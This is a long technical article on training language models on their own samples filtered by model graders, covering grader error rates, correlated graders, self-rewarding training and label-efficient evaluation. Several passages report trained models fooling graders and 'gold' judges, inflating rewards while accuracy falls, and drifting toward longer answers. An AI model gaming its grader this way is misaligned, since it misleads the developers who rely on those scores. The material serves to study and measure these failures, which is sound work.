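The figures for the second and third rounds are each the best score from four grading thresholds. In the third round, three of the four thresholds gave scores below 43.3%, so the apparent gain of 0.8 points may be luck. The last row shows that the model could still improve a good deal, but the self-grading was limiting it.

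In a balanced test of 100 answers, the untrained model accepted 26 of 50 correct ones and 21 of 50 incorrect ones, so the ratio of TPR to FPR was only 1.24. On puzzles with two or three people, the three rounds multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, 1.2 and 1.05. These factors come from a different training method, but we would expect such a decline if a growing share of the remaining errors were ones the model could not recognise.

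Pass@32 stayed largely unchanged, which again suggests better reliability rather than new ability. The larger Gemma 3 12B did much better when it revised its answers using its own criticism, reaching 52.8% in one round, compared with 53.6% for training with the true answers. The ceiling therefore depends on how well the model can judge and correct its own work, so it may differ between models.

### Restarting, keeping old data and mixing in original data

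If fine-tuning fit the kept set exactly, the model would match that set whether a round started from the original weights or the latest ones. When the fit is only partial, the starting weights matter a great deal. Suppose each fine-tuning run moves the model half the distance, in log-odds, from its starting point to the kept set. The fault that always passes the grader would then spread as follows.

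| Starting weights | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 3% | 10% | 27% | 100% |
| Original model | 3% | 6% | 8% | 10% |

Restarting limits the total change, useful or not, because every run must cover the distance from the original model again. The limit loosens as each run fits its training samples more closely. If each run covered 95% of the distance, the limit in log-odds would be 19 times as far from the original. This may help explain why restarting did not protect Yoon and colleagues' closely fitted image models.

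Qi and colleagues continued from the latest model in every round, so their results do not show whether restarting would have helped. The direct evidence on filtered fine-tuning comes from Singh and colleagues, who compared the two approaches and found that restarting worked better. Restarting is also the safer default when the grader has known blind spots.

The next choice is what to train on. The table shows the effect of the same fault with exact fitting. "Original" means samples from the model before the first round.

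| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest accepted samples only | 10% | 55% | 93% | 100% |
| Accepted samples from all rounds | 10% | 32% | 50% | 100% |
| Half latest accepted, half original | 5% | 20% | 37% | 46% |
| One tenth latest accepted, nine tenths original | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Keeping accepted samples from earlier rounds slows the model's drift toward the grader's errors but does not stop it, because the same grader accepted those samples. They can still preserve skills that the latest model has begun to lose, as Meta reported for rhyming in Llama 2. Including a fixed share of original data in each round limits how far the model drifts.

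Ferbach and colleagues prove such a limit for their setting. If people choose among four samples and the chosen samples make up 10% of the training data, the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds 0.41. The proof covers only small shares of chosen samples, below 25% when there are four to choose from. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* by Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) reaches the related conclusion that models trained on one another's unfiltered output remain stable if the synthetic share is small enough.

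Mixing in the original model's samples also brings back its mistakes. With a base accuracy of 30% and a TPR/FPR of 4.5, a half-and-half mix would keep accuracy from rising above about 58%, however many rounds the developer ran. Correct human solutions don't add these mistakes, so they are better when available.

A new round can also use new prompts. Qi and colleagues reached 44.8% when the second self-graded round used puzzles with four or five people, compared with 43.3% when it repeated the smaller puzzles. The difference is within the noise, but new prompts at least produce errors that the grader has not already filtered out.

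### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop is that the pass rate is rising while accuracy on trusted labels stays flat. The pass rate tends to rise whether or not the model improves, so it is never enough on its own to justify another round. With trusted labels for the latest model's samples, a developer can also check before training whether the samples the grader keeps are more accurate than the full set. If they aren't, the grader has stopped adding information about correctness. A rising false positive rate is an earlier warning, but measuring it requires fresh labels each round because the mistakes change.

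Falling variety is another reason, particularly if the developer plans further rounds or will sample many answers per question. Counting distinct correct answers in the training data can miss this loss. In Strozzi's experiment, the number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the collected training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, even as the trained model solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts. The developer should therefore compare the latest model with the original on held-out prompts, using the same large number of attempts for both. If the grader gives scores, it is also worth tracking their spread, since a filter has little to select when all the samples score alike.

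A score that the grader does not use can reveal harm that the grader's own measure misses, as the negative ELBO did for the digits. Useful scores include performance on a related task, answer length, and the share of answers with each suspicious feature found in the blind-spot search. One bad reading may be noise, but two rounds of decline in an important measure justify going back to an earlier version. The developer can do this only if they have saved the weights from every round.

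The gain from the last round should also exceed the variation between training runs. In Strozzi's second round, one of the four runs got worse on the easier tasks. A developer who tries several thresholds in each round and keeps the best score will seem to make progress even when there is none, so the final comparison needs problems that weren't used to choose the threshold, as does the comparison with the matched control.

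When progress stops, a better grader may help more than another round with the same one. After two self-graded rounds, Qi and colleagues gained at most 0.8 points from a third self-graded round, but 9.3 points when they graded the third round with the true answers.

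## Using a separate model as the grader when no human checks the output

In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the model's own grading came to limit its progress. When no answer key or set of tests can replace that grading, the usual remedy is a second language model, which can grade millions of samples that nobody will read. This makes large runs affordable, but it also means that nothing outside the two models corrects the standard they apply.

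### What a verdict adds

A model that trains on its own unfiltered samples learns nothing new on average. A grader adds information that the model did not use when it wrote the sample. This information may come from different training data, greater ability, or working through the problem a second time. It reaches the model only through one accept-or-reject verdict per sample.

Information theory can measure how much information a grader's verdict provides. If 30% of samples are correct, the uncertainty about whether a given sample is correct is 0.88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A verdict from a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 removes 0.33 bits of that uncertainty on average. A written solution would provide much more information, because it shows which steps to take. The verdict only selects among solutions the model has already produced, so a grader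 that can solve a problem cannot pass the method on to a model that never samples it.

### What is lost without a reader

A person who reads accepted samples can overrule wrong verdicts and notice when the grading instructions reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a reinforcement learning study in which graders scored answers against rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should contain. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of newly credited points that the answers did not deserve grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong grader. Yet judges that worked without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, apparently because the strong grader applied the rubric well but the rubric rewarded the wrong things.

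Measurement also suffers if the grader that filtered the samples scores the trained model, because every fault it misses counts as a success. In the seven-round example of the previous section, a developer with no other measure would have seen only the rising pass rate and missed the fall in accuracy. Real runs have shown the same pattern. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, the model earned a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising.

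Using another model as examiner does not always help. In another study from the survey, researchers trained models against graders that reason before they decide, and the resulting answers also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to measure true quality. The answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. These are reinforcement learning results, and a model has far more opportunity to adapt to its grader over hundreds of updates than in one round of filtering. But even without such adaptation, the examiner will mismeasure quality whenever it and the grader miss the same flaws.

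### Four choices of grader

| Grader | What it adds | What it probably misses | Cost of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampled model itself | A second look at the problem | Its own misconceptions | Low, with no second model to run |
| A sibling from the same family | A different size or fine-tuning | Misconceptions from shared training data | Depends on its size |
| A stronger model | Ability to solve problems that the sampled model cannot | Plausible mistakes on problems that are hard for both | High |
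| A model from another family | Different training data and habits | Mistakes that most language models make | Depends on its size |

The last two rows overlap because a stronger model can come from the same family or a different one.

The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. If the grader is ten times as large as the sampled model and its reasoning is half as long as the sample, each verdict takes five times as much computation as drawing the sample. Self-grading with verdicts of the same length would take half as much computation as drawing the sample, so the same total computation would produce four times as many graded samples. The extra samples would not raise the precision of the kept set.

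*When Does Verification Pay Off?* has the widest comparison of these arrangements, covering 37 models and nine sets of problems. The verifier gain, or improvement from filtering, was smallest when models graded themselves, slightly larger when they graded models from the same family, and largest when they graded models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were not better at grading themselves. More accurate models accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

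Similarity between the solver and the grader seems to be part of the reason. The researchers converted each model's solutions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and found that the closer two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the grader accepted. Another possible reason is that some models already check their work as they write, and a model that has missed a mistake once has a good chance of missing it again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

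The comparison does not fully separate family from strength. A strong model grading itself is grading a strong solver, but its average for other families includes weak solvers, whose mistakes are easier to spot, as an experiment described below found. Some of the apparent leniency towards relatives may therefore come from the difficulty of grading strong solvers' work. A cleaner test would keep the solver fixed and compare two equally able graders, only one of which is related to it. Family names are also only a rough guide to independence. This study counts its DeepSeek models as a separate family from Qwen, although they are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

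These results bear on self-preference, the tendency of a grader to favour its own output. A grader that gives its own answers higher scores isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. A higher acceptance rate for its own wrong answers is stronger evidence of bias, because quality can't justify accepting them. When the grader is used as a filter, every sample comes from the same model, so general leniency towards that model has the same effect as a lower acceptance threshold. The greater risk is that the grader is most lenient towards the mistakes it judges most plausible. When a model grades itself, those are likely to be the mistakes it makes most often, and filtering would then make them more common.

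The kind of problem matters as much as the choice of grader. Mathematics and logic puzzles gave larger gains than tests of factual knowledge. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking the date of a treaty requires knowing the date. For factual questions, a grader with the same knowledge as the sampled model adds little, even if it comes from a different model family.

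Self-grading takes few resources and can still be worthwhile. Lee and Liang improved Qwen3-4B this way, although its model family gained almost nothing from self-grading in this comparison. They required repeated checks to agree, which is much stricter than relying on a single verdict.

### A stronger model that selected no better than chance

Feng and colleagues found that a stronger model is not automatically a better grader when selecting news summaries for training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it write one summary for every article. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 on a selected 12.5%, 25% or 50% of these summaries.

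In one version, Llama-3 selected the summaries, after fine-tuning had made it better at the task than Llama-2. In another, Llama-2 selected from its own summaries. Both kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Training on Llama-3's selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Training on Llama-2's own selection produced a model that beat the original Llama-2. Selecting by word overlap with the human summaries worked best. With that rule, training on an eighth of the model's summaries beat training on the full set of human ones.

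This is weaker support for self-grading than it seems. Each article had only one summary, so choosing summaries also meant choosing articles. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and that the gain came from a better selection of articles out of a larger pool than it had trained on before. Llama-3 scored the summaries by how predictable they were, rather than judging them as a prompted grader would, and a good text can be hard to predict when it is in another model's style.

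Their eigenvalue experiment tests self-selection more directly, because the model chose among several answers to the same problem. Its answer was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of problems when it wrote only one, and on 19.2% when it chose the one it rated most likely from 50 candidates. At least one of the 50 was that accurate on 60.4% of problems, so the model often failed to choose an accurate answer when it had one.

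The breakdown point e*, which Feng and colleagues adapted to similarity scores, did predict the outcome for the summaries. Graders with a higher e* led to better models after training. Llama-3's ability to write good summaries was no substitute for measuring e*. A developer can estimate e* before training, but needs trusted labels for some of the sampled model's own output.

### Error rates of model graders

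Model graders usually err towards accepting. Besides the grader that accepted a third of wrong mathematics answers, Gupta and Joshi report a weak rubric grader that gave undeserved credit 10.3% of the time on medical questions and withheld deserved credit 6.8% of the time. On science questions the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The "true" verdicts came from a panel of leading language models, so these rates exclude mistakes that the panel shared with the grader. Some graders accept answers with no content.

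Model graders can also reject correct work. When language models wrote tests for software repairs instead of judging the repairs directly, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct reference repair. A developer who switches from a model that judges repairs to one that writes tests may therefore get wrong rejections in place of wrong acceptances.

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and graded one another's solutions without a reference answer. As the problems got harder, graders recognised correct solutions less often, but there was no clear trend in how often they rejected wrong ones. Graders tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems their own solutions are often wrong. On the problems the researchers classed as hard, 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake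 of this kind.

A stronger grader helps more on problems of medium difficulty than on hard mathematics problems. On the medium problems, grading accuracy rose steadily with the grader's own ability to solve problems. On the hard ones, the average of the rates for accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones levelled off at about 0.65 however able the grader was, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

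### Better models make mistakes that are harder to reject

The strength of the sampled model had the largest effect on how many wrong answers the grader accepted. In mathematics, the share of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted (its FPR) was 32% for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% for the stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had answered wrong at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes did not simply come from harder problems.

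Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the kinds of mistakes that models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other visible errors. Strong models do this less often, but they might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the omission, so the result reads like a correct solution.

For example, suppose a grader used as a filter has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.95 for both solvers, and the weaker solver has a base accuracy of 0.4 and the stronger one 0.8.

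| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| TPR/FPR | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Precision of the kept set | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Information per verdict, in bits | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The samples kept from the stronger model are more accurate than those kept from the weaker one, but the stronger model's samples were nearly as accurate before filtering. Filtering with the grader raises accuracy by 26 percentage points for the weaker model and by two for the stronger one.

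The two solvers are different models, not one model before and after training, so the experiment does not measure how fast a grader becomes less reliable during a run. Qwen3-32B also comes from the same developer as the grader, and the similarity between them may explain part of that very low rejection rate. It cannot explain all of it, because the pattern was similar for nearly all graders and in all three subject areas. Gupta and Joshi think a similar decline is plausible for graders that have a reference answer, but consider it untested. A grader that compares the final answer with a key should be less sensitive to how convincing the working looks.

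A better grader adds little when the solver is strong. In mathematics, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave strong solvers similar improvements, and neither raised accuracy by more than about ten points. Filtering helped weak and medium solvers most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, but was only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. These results are for answering questions, but a filter that selects training data from the same samples would keep the same answers. A fixed grader should therefore help most in early rounds, when the solver is weakest.

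### Requiring two graders to agree

An obvious defence is to keep only the samples that two graders accept. If each has an FPR of a and their errors on wrong samples have a correlation of ρ, the share of wrong samples that both accept is

a² + ρ a(1 − a).

With a = 0.2, this is 0.04 if the errors are independent and 0.12 if their correlation is 0.5. The second grader then accepts 20% of the wrong samples that the first accepted if the errors are independent, and 60% if the correlation is 0.5. The same formula gives the joint TPR. The table uses a base accuracy of 0.3, a TPR of 0.9 for each grader, and the same correlation for correct and wrong samples.

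| | TPR | FPR | Precision | Draws per kept sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| Two graders, independent errors | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 3.7 |
| Two graders, correlation 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 2.9 |

Correlation removes more than half of the improvement. A less accurate second grader can therefore work better if its errors are independent of the first's. One with an FPR of 0.3 would reduce the joint FPR to 0.06, half of what the more accurate but correlated grader achieves. Adding a second grader need not double the grading cost, because it only grades the samples that the first accepted, which in this example is 41% of the total. It makes sense to run the cheaper grader first.

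Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated such errors are. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A label counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' error rates were between 28% and 36%, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k graders with an average correlation of ρ, it is

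k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For nine graders this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five graders give 1.96, and adding more similar graders can never raise the result above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent graders, even with access to the correct labels.

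Unanimity was still informative, since 90.9% of the labels were right on the 319 items where all nine models agreed. On the other 29 of those items, the nine models, which came from seven families, agreed on the same wrong label, and no rule for counting their votes would have exposed these errors.

The labelling task differs from grading worked solutions, and some of its sentence pairs are ambiguous enough to divide the human annotators. Disagreeing with a narrow majority is a mild error. But this ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two answers. The correlation of 0.39 covers all errors. The correlation between two graders' wrong acceptances may differ, and a developer has to measure it on samples known to be wrong.

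Faults that every grader misses also limit how far requiring agreement can lower the FPR. Suppose 5% of wrong samples contain such a fault and the graders' other errors are independent. Each grader still has an overall FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.9. Requiring two graders to accept a sample gives a combined FPR of 0.074, and requiring five gives 0.050. At a base accuracy of 0.3, going from two graders to five raises precision from 0.825 to 0.835, while the draws per kept sample rise from 3.4 to 4.7. With five graders, almost every wrong sample in the kept set has the shared fault.

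Graders can also lose their independence when a developer shows one grader another's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that gave an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the mark needed for acceptance, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. The effect was smallest for code review. In a limited test with one model, neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the model to ignore the note reduced the shift.

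All the random scores were low, so this experiment shows wrong rejections spreading from one grader to the next. For a filter, wrong acceptances that spread are more harmful. A second experiment, on human-labelled classification data from industry, suggests that wrong verdicts can spread in general. Showing the model an earlier wrong label made it change 10.18% of its correct judgements to that label. The remedy takes no extra work. The second grader should see the prompt and the sample, but not the first grader's score or reasoning.

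### What DeepSeek checked for R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes this kind of filter at scale. After a stage of reinforcement learning, the company drew several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with rules and others with DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model, which compared each sample with a reference answer to judge whether it was correct. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples for other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3's base model on the combined set.

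V3 was a sibling in this report's terms, because it and R1 descend from the same base model. That matters less here because V3 mainly had to compare each sample's answer with a reference answer from outside both models. It had no reference for the reasoning, so a sample with flawed steps and a correct answer could pass, like sample 6 in the pencil problem.

Human annotators had cleaned up the few thousand examples that started R1's training. The report describes no human review of the 600,000 accepted samples, gives no error rates for V3's judgments and includes no matched run on unfiltered samples. R1's success shows that training with such a filter can produce a strong model, but how much the filter contributed remains unknown.

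### Self-rewarding training and its defence

Self-rewarding training, which researchers at Meta and New York University introduced in 2024, uses the same model to generate and grade answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them against written criteria, and trains on pairs of its best and worst answers with direct preference optimization. The updated model then generates and grades the answers for the next round. Meta-rewarding training, introduced later that year, adds a step in which the model compares its own judgements and trains on the better ones.

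Both methods raised scores on conversation benchmarks, where language models also did the grading. Both also showed the drift one would expect when nobody corrects the grader. Answers grew much longer over the self-rewarding rounds, and the meta-rewarding team had to add a rule that favoured shorter answers. The judge's scores also rose towards the top of the scale, which left it less able to tell answers apart.

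Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, defend the approach with mathematics. They replace the written judgement with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. Each round maximises this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training reaches the optimum exactly, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

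p(y) × e^(β log p(y)) = p(y)^(1 + β),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. This is the same as lowering the temperature, so every round concentrates the model further on the answers it already prefers. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% against a single rival at 40% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

Their theorems concern how reliably this works with a limited number of samples. They measure a model's initial uncertainty by κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.5 has a κ of 2, and one that gives it 0.01 has a κ of 100. A round fails on a prompt if the favourite answer still has a probability of at most one half afterwards. For the hardest problems, Fu and colleagues prove that the failure rate after one round is at least about

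√(κ log|Π| / n),

where n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. An uncertain model may therefore gain little from a single round. Over repeated rounds the influence of the starting κ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n. This explains how a model that starts out unsure can become stable instead of degenerating.

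Making a model's answers more consistent can raise its accuracy substantially. Suppose the model's most likely answer is correct on 70% of prompts, with a probability of 0.6. On the other 30%, a wrong answer is the most likely, and the correct one has a probability of 0.2. Average accuracy starts at 48%, and perfect sharpening raises it to 70% with no outside information about correctness. But it also removes the correct answer from the other 30% of prompts, so pass@8 falls from 95% to 70%. The guarantee covers only the consistency of the model's answers, and whether that improves accuracy depends on how often the most likely answer was correct to begin with. The theory also leaves out the original method's written judgements, so it doesn't account for their tendency to reward length.

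Reinforcement learning experiments with similar rewards fit this account. Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding agreement with the majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2% when it trained on a small set of problems. In one study with larger training sets, every reward of this kind first sharpened the model and eventually ruined it, within roughly 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. Another study pooled results from three models and found that they had lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

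Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards for reinforcement learning but a mostly incorrect training set when used as a filter. At the start of one run, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Most samples gave wrong answers that differed from the majority answer, so they correctly received no reward. A filter gains little from these correct rejections because it discards the rejected samples. If it kept one sample per problem that agreed with the majority, only 37% of its training set would be correct.

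## Checking a finished run with few trusted labels

After a run, the developer has thousands of grades but doesn't know which ones are wrong. With a few hundred trusted labels, the developer can estimate what fraction of the kept samples is correct, and how often the grader accepted wrong samples or rejected correct ones. These estimates hold only for the model that produced the samples, so the developer has to repeat the check on the trained model's output.

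### Labelling accepted and rejected samples

If the grader accepted 4,200 of 10,000 samples, most of the trusted labels should go to a random sample of those 4,200, because the model trained on them. A smaller random sample of the 5,800 rejected answers shows what the filter threw away.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4,200 | 5,800 |
| Labelled at random | 200 | 100 |
| Correct among those labelled | 180 | 7 |
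| Estimated correct in total | 3,780 | 406 |
| Estimated wrong in total | 420 | 5,394 |

The estimated precision is 90%. The grader accepted about 420 of 5,814 wrong samples, an FPR of 7%, and rejected about 406 of 4,186 correct ones, an FNR of 10%. The scaling in the last two rows is needed because the developer labelled a larger share of the accepted samples than of the rejected ones. Counting only the labelled samples would give an FPR of 20 out of 113, or 18%.

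For a share p measured on n random samples, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 20 of 200 samples are wrong, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, so the true share of wrong samples is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

The formula breaks down when the developer finds no errors, since it then gives a margin of zero. The developer can instead calculate the error rate at which a random sample would contain no errors only 5% of the time. For 300 samples, (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 1%, so the error rate could still be about 1% even if all 300 are correct. Similarly, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing a fault present in 1% of the kept set, because 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. The feature search described earlier is better at finding rare faults. Any extra labels it prompts must be kept out of the random sample, because they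 would overstate the grader's error rate.

Checking a strict grader takes more labels on the rejected samples. If the grader accepts only 500 of 10,000 samples, and 3 of 100 labelled rejected samples are correct, the true share of rejected samples that are correct could be from 1% to 8.5%. If 450 of the accepted samples are correct, the FNR could then be from 18% to 64%.

The developer should also calculate precision separately for easy, medium and hard prompts. In the earlier example of pooling, 235 of the 1,405 accepted samples came from hard prompts, so about 33 of 200 random labels would be for hard prompts. If 6 of those 33 samples were correct, the interval for precision on hard prompts would be 9% to 34%. Though wide, that interval is enough to show that most accepted samples from hard prompts are wrong, even though overall precision is 74%.

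These intervals assume independent samples. Labelling eight answers to each of 25 prompts also gives 200 labels, but if errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.53, as in the answer-checker study mentioned earlier, the 200 labels are only as informative as about 42 independent ones.

Labellers should not see the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, used a labelling form that showed the verdict, and acknowledges that this biases labels towards the verdict. Answer keys should not automatically be treated as trusted labels either. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded steps from mathematics solutions.

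### Correcting the grader's reported accuracy

After training, the developer can run the same grader on thousands of new samples, but the pass rate is not the model's accuracy. Rearranging the earlier pass-rate formula, with Z for the pass rate and θ for the accuracy, gives

θ = (Z − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a pass rate of 54% implies an accuracy of 40%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the direction of the error depends on the model being graded. With this grader, the pass rate overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%.

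The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. Suppose training leaves accuracy at 40% but teaches the model to make more convincing mistakes, so that the FPR rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The pass rate rises to 66%. Correcting it with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 60%, so the run appears to have raised accuracy by 20 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two different models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, had a TPR − FPR of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The correction made the comparison worse because it divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies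 any mismatch in the rates.

Small label sets cause problems for the same reason. In the recommendation study, one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Combining many verdicts with few labels

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, corrects the grader's pass rate without needing separate error rates. The developer labels a random subset of the trained model's samples, calculates how much the grader's pass rate on that subset exceeds the true accuracy, and subtracts the difference from the pass rate on all samples. In the example, 200 random samples from the trained model would include about 60 wrong acceptances and 8 wrong rejections. The grader therefore overstates accuracy by 52 out of 200, or 26 points, and subtracting this from the 66% pass rate gives 40%.

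A tuned version starts from the accuracy of the labelled samples and uses the verdicts only to adjust it:

θ = labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on the unlabelled samples − pass rate on the labelled samples).

If the labelled samples happened to pass more often than the rest, they were probably easier or luckier than average, so the second term lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and λ should be smaller when the grader is weaker. The best value here is about 0.42. The next table compares the methods for 10,000 graded samples and 200 labels.

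| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with no correction | 66% | 0.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from before training | 60% | 8.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, new error rates | 40% | 15.1 |
| The 200 labels alone | 40% | 6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 40% | 7.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 40% | 6.2 |

The most precise estimate is also the most misleading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled samples are a random subset, as they are here.

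Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled samples are not a random subset. If the developer chose equal numbers of correct and wrong answers to label, the accuracy of the labelled set would not measure the model's accuracy, and Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference would be biased. Rogan–Gladen would still work, provided the grader's TPR and FPR were the same for the labelled samples and the rest. Both rates vary with difficulty, so this assumption is safer within a group of similar prompts than across all prompts.

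It may also be better to ignore the grader and measure accuracy from the trusted labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can beat the labels alone only when the grader gets more than about 85% of each right. None of the seven graders they tested reached the required quality on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

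### Why the savings rarely exceed a factor of two

The tuned method reduces the margin from 6.8 points to 6.2, which makes 200 labels worth about 240. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same random labels and yes/no verdicts. However many verdicts the developer collects, they multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels:

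ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(TPR − FPR)² / (Z(1 − Z)).

The main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is correct. Using the grader's verdicts then helps at most as much as doubling the number of trusted labels. These conditions usually hold once a developer's model has become as good as its grader.

The saving is often much smaller. If a model is correct 90% of the time and the grader judges 90% of the model's samples correctly, with a TPR of 0.94 and an FPR of 0.46, the saving is only a factor of 1.27. High agreement does not guarantee any saving, because a grader that accepted 90% of this model's samples at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time while providing no information about which samples are correct.

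In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat. The bound is also higher when checking is easier than solving. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises from two to four.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of one model. A developer who wants to know whether the filtered model beats its control needs fewer labels if they label only the problems where the two models disagree, a method that *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops for model updates. Where the models give the same answer, neither gains on the other. Suppose they agree on 850 of 1,000 problems, and on the other 150 the filtered model alone is right 60 times and the control alone 30 times. The filtered model is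 then ahead by 3.0 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Labelling 150 problems chosen at random would leave a margin of about 4.8 points. Labelling only disagreements works best for short answers, where a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

A grader can help choose which disagreements to label first, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of being chosen and the estimate accounts for those chances. A bad grader then wastes labels but does not bias the estimate.

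### When no person reads the output

For some runs, there is no budget for human labels, or few people can judge the output. Four substitutes are available, and each leaves something different unchecked.

| Substitute | What it measures | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests kept out of the filter | Whether accepted programs work on new inputs | Faults on inputs that no test covers, and anything other than behaviour |
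| Planted samples with known faults | The grader's FPR for those faults | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Tasks with known answers | The model's accuracy and the grader's errors on real samples | Different behaviour on tasks without known answers, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| A second grader from another family | Where the two graders disagree | Mistakes that both accept |

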